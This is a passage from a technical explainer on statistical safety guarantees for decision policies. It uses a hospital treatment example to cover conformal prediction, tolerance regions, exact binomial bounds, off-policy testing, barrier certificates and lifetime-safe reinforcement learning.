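Suppose 20 policies all produce the same distribution of returns, with no ties, and the hospital has 99 separate calibration episodes for each. If the model makes the same prediction for every patient, the lower limit for each policy is the tenth-lowest return in its calibration set. For a policy chosen in advance, the next patient's return falls below the limit 10 percent of the time. If the hospital instead chooses the policy with the highest limit, this happens about 16 percent of the time. The policies are equally good, so the hospital has only picked the calibration set with the fewest bad outcomes. The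 new episode's score can no longer be ranked as if it were one more calibration score, because the calibration episodes influenced the choice and the new one did not.

One remedy is to set aside fresh records for calibration after choosing the policy, as Zhang and colleagues did with the short-video data and as Seldonian algorithms do for their safety tests. The alternative is to include the choice of policy in the calibration.

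Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, do this for a single choice between treating and not treating, with outcomes that are either good or bad. They define harm as a bad outcome for someone who would have had a good one without treatment. If a treatment helps 60 percent of people and harms the other 40 percent by the same amount, a policy that maximises the average outcome treats everyone and harms 40 percent of them. Their method instead ensures that

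Pr( the new person is treated and harmed ) ≤ α.

For each new person, the method measures the evidence against harm and recommends treatment only if that evidence is strong enough. Harm can't be observed directly, because nobody is seen both with and without treatment, so the method relies on observable substitutes. For example, a treated person with a good outcome can't have been harmed. In randomised experiments, the guarantee holds at any sample size.

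The limit is a fraction of everyone, including people the policy leaves untreated. If the policy treats only a fifth of people, an α of 0.1 would still allow half of those treated to be harmed.

### How far a new policy may depart from a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy and a second policy, optimised for reward, whose risks are unknown. It uses records from the safe policy to set a limit on how closely the deployed policy may follow the optimised one.

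The method caps the optimised policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy gives a standard drug to 90 percent of patients and a new drug to 10 percent, while the optimised policy gives them to 20 and 80 percent. If the new drug causes a dangerous reaction in 30 percent of patients and the standard drug never does, different caps have these effects:

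| Cap, β | Share given the new drug | Chance of a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 67% | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 24% |

With a limit of 20 percent, the best cap is 4. The hospital doesn't know the reaction rates, so the method estimates the risk at each cap by reweighting the safe policy's records. To be cautious, it counts the new episode as having the worst possible loss. At the lowest cap, all the weights are equal. With 99 records, the policy therefore meets the 20 percent limit if at most 19 contain a violation, because the assumed violation brings the total to 20 out of 100. The method then raises the cap step by step until a value fails the check, and keeps the value before it.

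The guarantee concerns the expected loss in the next episode. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the probability of a violation, so the theorem limits a failure probability. For losses between 0 and B, the limit is

α + max(α, B−α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 24 percent. This extra term is the price of letting the calibration data choose the policy.

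The theorem assumes that the safe policy's true risk is at most α and that it passes the check on the calibration data. Every action possible under one policy must be possible under the others, and the method has to know the probabilities each policy assigns. The kinds of cases that arise must stay the same. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute when the records come from several successive policies, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations in their experiments.

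One experiment imitates the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which broke feasibility rules, and learned from the results over several rounds. Without a limit, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80 percent. The method kept the share within the chosen limits. Limits somewhat above 60 percent led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because fewer evaluations were wasted. Such a high limit makes sense only where a failure does little harm. In another experiment, which selected training data for prediction models, the method kept violations within a 20 percent limit while the models' errors fell.

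The method would be harder to apply to a whole course of treatment. With a language model, it can draw a complete sequence and discard it before anyone uses it. A hospital can't draw a course of twelve doses in advance, because each dose depends on how the patient responded to the last. The method would have to cap each decision separately, and the ratios would again multiply from step to step.

### One probability for both draws

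These guarantees are marginal, so the 10 percent error rate is an average over both the draw of the calibration data and the draw of the new episode, with no separate δ for an unlucky dataset. Before a hospital collects its calibration data, it can expect at most 100 errors in 1,000 predictions. Once it has the data, the expected number may be higher. If half of the possible calibration sets gave an error rate of 5 percent and the other half 15 percent, the guarantee would hold, but a hospital with one of the worse sets should expect 150 errors. The same applies to Jin and Egami's limit on harm, which allows an average of at most mα harmed people among m new ones.

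The probability also averages over different kinds of patients. Suppose 80 percent of patients are mildly ill and their intervals are always correct, while the intervals for the severely ill are correct only half the time. Overall coverage is the promised 90 percent, but all the errors affect the severely ill. Taufiq and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each group, which gives each group its own guarantee but leaves fewer records for each calibration. Prinster and colleagues consider their guarantee suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular case.

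*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) constructs intervals that suit a hospital with only one dataset, because for most datasets the intervals' coverage holds with the dataset fixed.

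## Bounds that state a failure rate and a confidence level together

Wan and colleagues put one probability inside another. With p(D) again standing for the failure probability once the dataset D is fixed, their guarantee has the form

Pr( p(D) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over datasets, while p(D) is over new episodes. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this *dataset-conditional guarantee* means that at least 95 of every 100 datasets the hospital could have collected would give a failure rate of at most 10 percent. For Wan and colleagues, an episode fails when its return falls outside the prediction interval, but the guarantee has the same form if failure means that the patient dies.

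### Tolerance regions

Hulsman traces statements of this kind to Samuel Wilks, who showed in 1941 how to use ranked observations to set limits that contain a chosen share of a population with a chosen confidence. Such limits form a *tolerance region*.

Suppose the hospital records the returns of 59 patients under a fixed policy, and the lowest is 4. If more than 5 percent of future patients would do worse than the lowest of the 59, then none of the 59 came from the worst-off 5 percent of the population. The chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The hospital can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of future patients will have a return below 4. The argument works for any distribution of returns. The hospital would need 93 patients to be equally confident that at most 5 percent of future returns will fall outside the range between the lowest and highest recorded.

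Wilks's method applied to a single measured quantity. Abraham Wald extended it to several quantities at once in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of any shape in 1947.

### How far one calibration set can stray

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018) shows that split conformal prediction amounts to applying Wilks's method to the prediction errors. In the earlier example with 99 calibration episodes and a 10 percent error rate, the cut-off was the 90th smallest score. Replacing each score with the share of the population that has lower scores gives 99 random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The true coverage of the hospital's limits is the 90th smallest of these numbers.

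That number follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation about 0.03. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this is exact if no scores tie, and otherwise the Beta distribution bounds coverage from below. The marginal guarantee concerns only the mean. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the distribution's lower tail determines how often an unlucky calibration set occurs. Here about 46 percent of calibration sets give coverage below 90 percent, and about 6 percent below 85 percent. With 999 episodes, the standard deviation falls to about 0.009.

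Vovk observed this kind of variation in a spam detection test. With a target error rate of 5 percent, eight random splits of the data gave error rates from 4.1 to 7.7 percent. Some of the spread comes from the limited number of test messages.

To get a dataset-conditional guarantee, the hospital uses a higher score as its cut-off. If the true error rate were 10 percent, 99 episodes would contain four or fewer errors only 2.5 percent of the time, but five or fewer 6.1 percent of the time. For δ = 0.05, the hospital can therefore allow four errors and use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. This lowers every patient's lower limit somewhat, but the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the limits will be wrong for at most 10 percent of its patients. Averaged over datasets, the limits will be wrong for 5 percent of patients, well below the 14.5 percent bound from the general formula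 for combining α and δ.

Some methods have a marginal guarantee but no dataset-conditional one. *Full* conformal prediction uses every record both to fit the model and to rank the errors, which generally gives narrower intervals than splitting the records between the two tasks. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, prove that with some prediction algorithms, a share of datasets close to α produces intervals that are almost always wrong. For a million records and α = 0.1, that share is at least 7.7 percent. The proof shows that such algorithms exist, not that common ones behave this badly, but a hospital using full conformal prediction needs further assumptions to rule this out.

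### Counting episodes without a failure

A tolerance limit leaves the data to determine which return counts as low. If the hospital has already defined failure, it can run the policy for n episodes and count the failures. The simplest test, which Cloete and colleagues used on their safe policy, requires none. If the true failure probability is α or more, the chance of n clean episodes is at most (1−α)ⁿ. This is no more than δ when

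n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1−α).

The number of clean episodes required is:

| Failure ceiling, α | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 66 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 | 13,815,504 |

As in the bound of Kearns and colleagues, the number of episodes required grows with log(1/δ), but it grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the failure ceiling. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million, a factor of 50,000, therefore requires less than five times as many episodes, while lowering α by a factor of 1,000 requires about 1,000 times as many. A hospital that treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year would need about 3,000 years to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a policy fails at most once in a million episodes.

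A policy also has to fail much less often than the ceiling allows to have a good chance of passing. In the test with 2,995 episodes, a policy that fails on average once in 2,000 episodes, half the allowed rate, passes only 22 percent of the time. One that fails once in 10,000 episodes passes 74 percent of the time.

### When some episodes fail

The same reasoning works when there are k failures in the test. The hospital looks for the largest failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures in n episodes is at least δ. This is the *exact binomial* or *Clopper-Pearson* upper bound. Vovk notes that it closely resembles the dataset-conditional guarantee for conformal prediction, which uses the number of errors the method allows instead of the number observed.

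To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001, the hospital needs about 4,700 episodes if one fails, 6,300 if two fail and 17,000 if ten fail. With 100 failures it needs about 118,000, a recorded failure rate of 0.00085. The more failures the hospital observes, the closer the bound is to the recorded rate. The hospital has to fix the number of episodes in advance. If it kept adding episodes until the bound fell below 0.001, the 95 percent confidence level would no longer apply.

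Hoeffding's inequality is simpler than the exact bound but much weaker when failures are rare. After 1,000 clean episodes, it limits the failure probability to 3.9 percent, while the exact bound limits it to 0.3 percent. Hoeffding's error bar depends only on the number of episodes, so the number needed to show a ceiling of α grows as 1/α². A ceiling of 0.001 would take about 1.5 million clean episodes, compared with 2,995 for the exact bound.

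### Testing a policy on someone else's episodes

These counts apply only if the test episodes come from the policy the hospital will deploy. Logged episodes usually come from a different policy, and if that policy was cautious, they may contain almost no evidence about the risks of a bolder one.

Suppose doctors give a drug to one patient in 1,000, and it causes a dangerous reaction in 10 percent of those who take it. No other treatment causes a dangerous reaction. A file of 3,000 records will contain about three uses of the drug, and there is a 74 percent chance that it contains no reactions. From a file with no reactions, we could correctly conclude that the doctors' own policy rarely fails. But a new policy that gives the drug to everyone will fail 10 percent of the time, and only about three records show what the drug does. If three patients took the drug and none had a reaction, the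 upper bound on the new policy's failure probability is 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Wan and colleagues select logged records that resemble episodes of the new policy. For each record, they divide the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action by the old policy's. They then keep the record with a probability equal to that ratio divided by the largest such ratio. In the earlier example with treatments A and B, where the ratios were 0.625 and 2.5, the method keeps every record of treatment B and a quarter of those of treatment A. The kept records are like independent episodes of the new policy, so the exact binomial calculation applies to them. As before, the hospital has to know or estimate how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment.

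On average the method keeps 1/B of the logged records, here 40 percent, so to get 2,995 usable records the hospital would need to log about 7,500. Wan and colleagues consider only single decisions. If the same selection were applied to whole episodes of twelve such decisions, it would keep about one episode in 60,000, and the hospital would need nearly 180 million logged episodes.

A few new episodes can therefore be more useful than a large log. In an example from Steier, a policy that moves at random through a grid generates 5,000 episodes. These rarely reach the places that a trained policy visits, so his procedure does not approve the trained policy. The user then collects 200 episodes with the trained policy, adding some random actions to explore poorly covered areas. This triples the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative), and the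 trained policy's certificate falls to 0.12, below the tolerance of 0.15.

That certificate concerns expected return, and there would still be little evidence about rare failures. Even 200 episodes without a failure, all from the exact policy being deployed, would show only that it fails in at most 1.5 percent of episodes, with 95 percent confidence.

### Three probabilities in one certificate

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, consider a system whose workings are unknown. At each step, its next state depends on its present state and a random disturbance. The aim is to show that it will stay inside a *safe set* of states. Their certificate has three levels:

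1. With confidence at least 1−δ over the sampled transitions, a certificate that the method issues is correct.
2. A correct certificate means that at least a share 1−α₁ of the states in the safe set are low-risk.
3. From a low-risk state, the system stays in the safe set at the next step with probability at least 1−α₂.

The method looks for a *barrier function*, which is negative outside the safe set and zero or more inside it. If the function's value after a step is always at least a fixed positive fraction of its value before, a system that starts inside can't leave. The method fits a function with m adjustable coefficients to N sampled transitions and issues a certificate only if all of them satisfy this condition. It needs

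N ≥ (2 / α₁α₂) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1).

The product α₁α₂ comes from Markov's inequality. When both are 0.05, the sample has to show that a random state and a random disturbance together violate the condition with probability at most 0.0025. If more than 5 percent of states each had a risk above 5 percent, the overall probability would exceed 0.0025.

For four coefficients and δ = 0.000001, the formula gives 15,053 transitions. Raising δ to 0.05 reduces the number only to 6,397, while halving either α₁ or α₂ doubles it. A second design gives approximately the same guarantee by sampling 45 disturbances from each of 3,764 states. This uses fewer states but about 169,000 transitions.

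Both designs issued certificates in five of nine test problems. In one of these, Wu and colleagues simulated 1,000 next steps from each of a million states, and the system never left the safe set. In another problem, a predator-prey model, some disturbances push the system out of the safe set, and neither design issued a certificate. A third method gives each state its own lower bound on safety, which suits such problems better.

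Nested probabilities are easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues correct an earlier theorem that two of them co-wrote. The earlier proof used the same samples to establish both the outer and the inner probability, while the new proof uses fresh disturbance samples for the inner one.

The certificate covers one step, and Wu and colleagues propose reapplying it at every step. They acknowledge that it does not guarantee safety for every possible course of events. One reason is that risks add up from step to step, as they did under the shield. With α₂ = 0.05, the chance of staying safe for twelve steps could be as low as 54 percent, even if every state along the way is low-risk.

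The other reason is the share α₁, which in their setup measures the volume of the safe set rather than how often the system visits each part of it. Suppose the system always drifts into a region that makes up 4 percent of the set and leaves the set from there. The certificate can still be correct, because at least 95 percent of states are low-risk, even though every episode ends in failure. Wu and colleagues reply that a state's safety depends on where it is, not on how likely the system is to visit it. That is true, but the failure rate of episodes depends on which states they pass through. Their theorems also allow other distributions of states, so sampling states as often as the system visits them would make α₁ more relevant to its behaviour.

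### From one episode to a whole deployment

Even a low failure rate can make at least one failure likely over a long deployment. If the policy is fixed and m episodes fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1−p)ᵐ.

| Failure probability per episode, p | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
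| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 episodes at or below 5 percent, the failure probability per episode, p, can be at most about 0.00005. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 58,400 test episodes without a failure. At these same levels, a deployment of any length requires roughly 58 test episodes for every episode of use.

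δ enters this calculation only once, because all the episodes share one dataset and one policy. With confidence 1−δ, the failure ceiling α holds for every patient, so the chance of any failure in the deployment is at most 1−(1−α)ᵐ. If the policy or the mix of patients changes along the way, the earlier test no longer supports the limit.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) presents Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), a method meant to ensure safety "throughout the entire process, from learning to operation". PLS first learns a policy from logged episodes, which carries no risk because the policy is not run during training. The policy takes two numbers as inputs, a target for the total reward and a target for the total *safety cost*, the sum of penalties for unsafe steps in an episode. The actual safety cost often differs from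 its target, so setting that target to the permitted budget, b, does not ensure that the policy stays within budget.

PLS therefore tries out different targets in the real environment. It predicts the results with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error bar for an unknown smooth function at every point. It starts from a pair of targets already known to be safe and moves only to others for which the upper end of the error bar on the cost is within the budget. The main safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1−Δ,

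J(π_j) ≤ b for every j,

where π_j is the policy in the j-th round of trials and J is its expected safety cost. A single Δ covers every round. To achieve this, the error bars widen slowly as the rounds go on. With 100 candidate pairs of targets and Δ = 0.05, they grow from 4.0 standard deviations in the first round to 5.9 in the hundredth.

The probability in this theorem is over the noise in the measured costs and over the unknown function, which Wachi and colleagues treat as a random draw from the Gaussian process. They justify this with a second theorem, in which the randomness comes from the logged dataset. As the number of logged episodes grows, the difference between the targets and the actual expected results increasingly resembles a Gaussian process, apart from a small bias. The second theorem assumes nearly deterministic transitions, which is plausible for some robots but not for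 sepsis patients. The safety theorem also relies on independent Gaussian noise, a known limit on how fast the cost can change with the targets, and the safe starting pair.

J is an average over episodes, so "lifetime safe" means that every policy PLS deploys stays within the budget on average. With a budget of 20, a policy satisfies the theorem's condition even if 95 percent of its episodes have a cost of 21, as long as the rest have a cost of 0. The theorem gives a maximum failure rate, b, to use in the deployment formula only if an episode's cost is 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise.

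Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task. PLS was the only one whose mean cost stayed within the budget on every task. One of the six used the same kind of policy but set the cost target equal to the budget. It exceeded the budget on two tasks, in one case by a factor of 2.2, so adjusting the targets made a difference. Five runs are too few to check a small Δ. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that "a small number of unsafe deployments may occur", partly because an accurate Gaussian process model is not always feasible.
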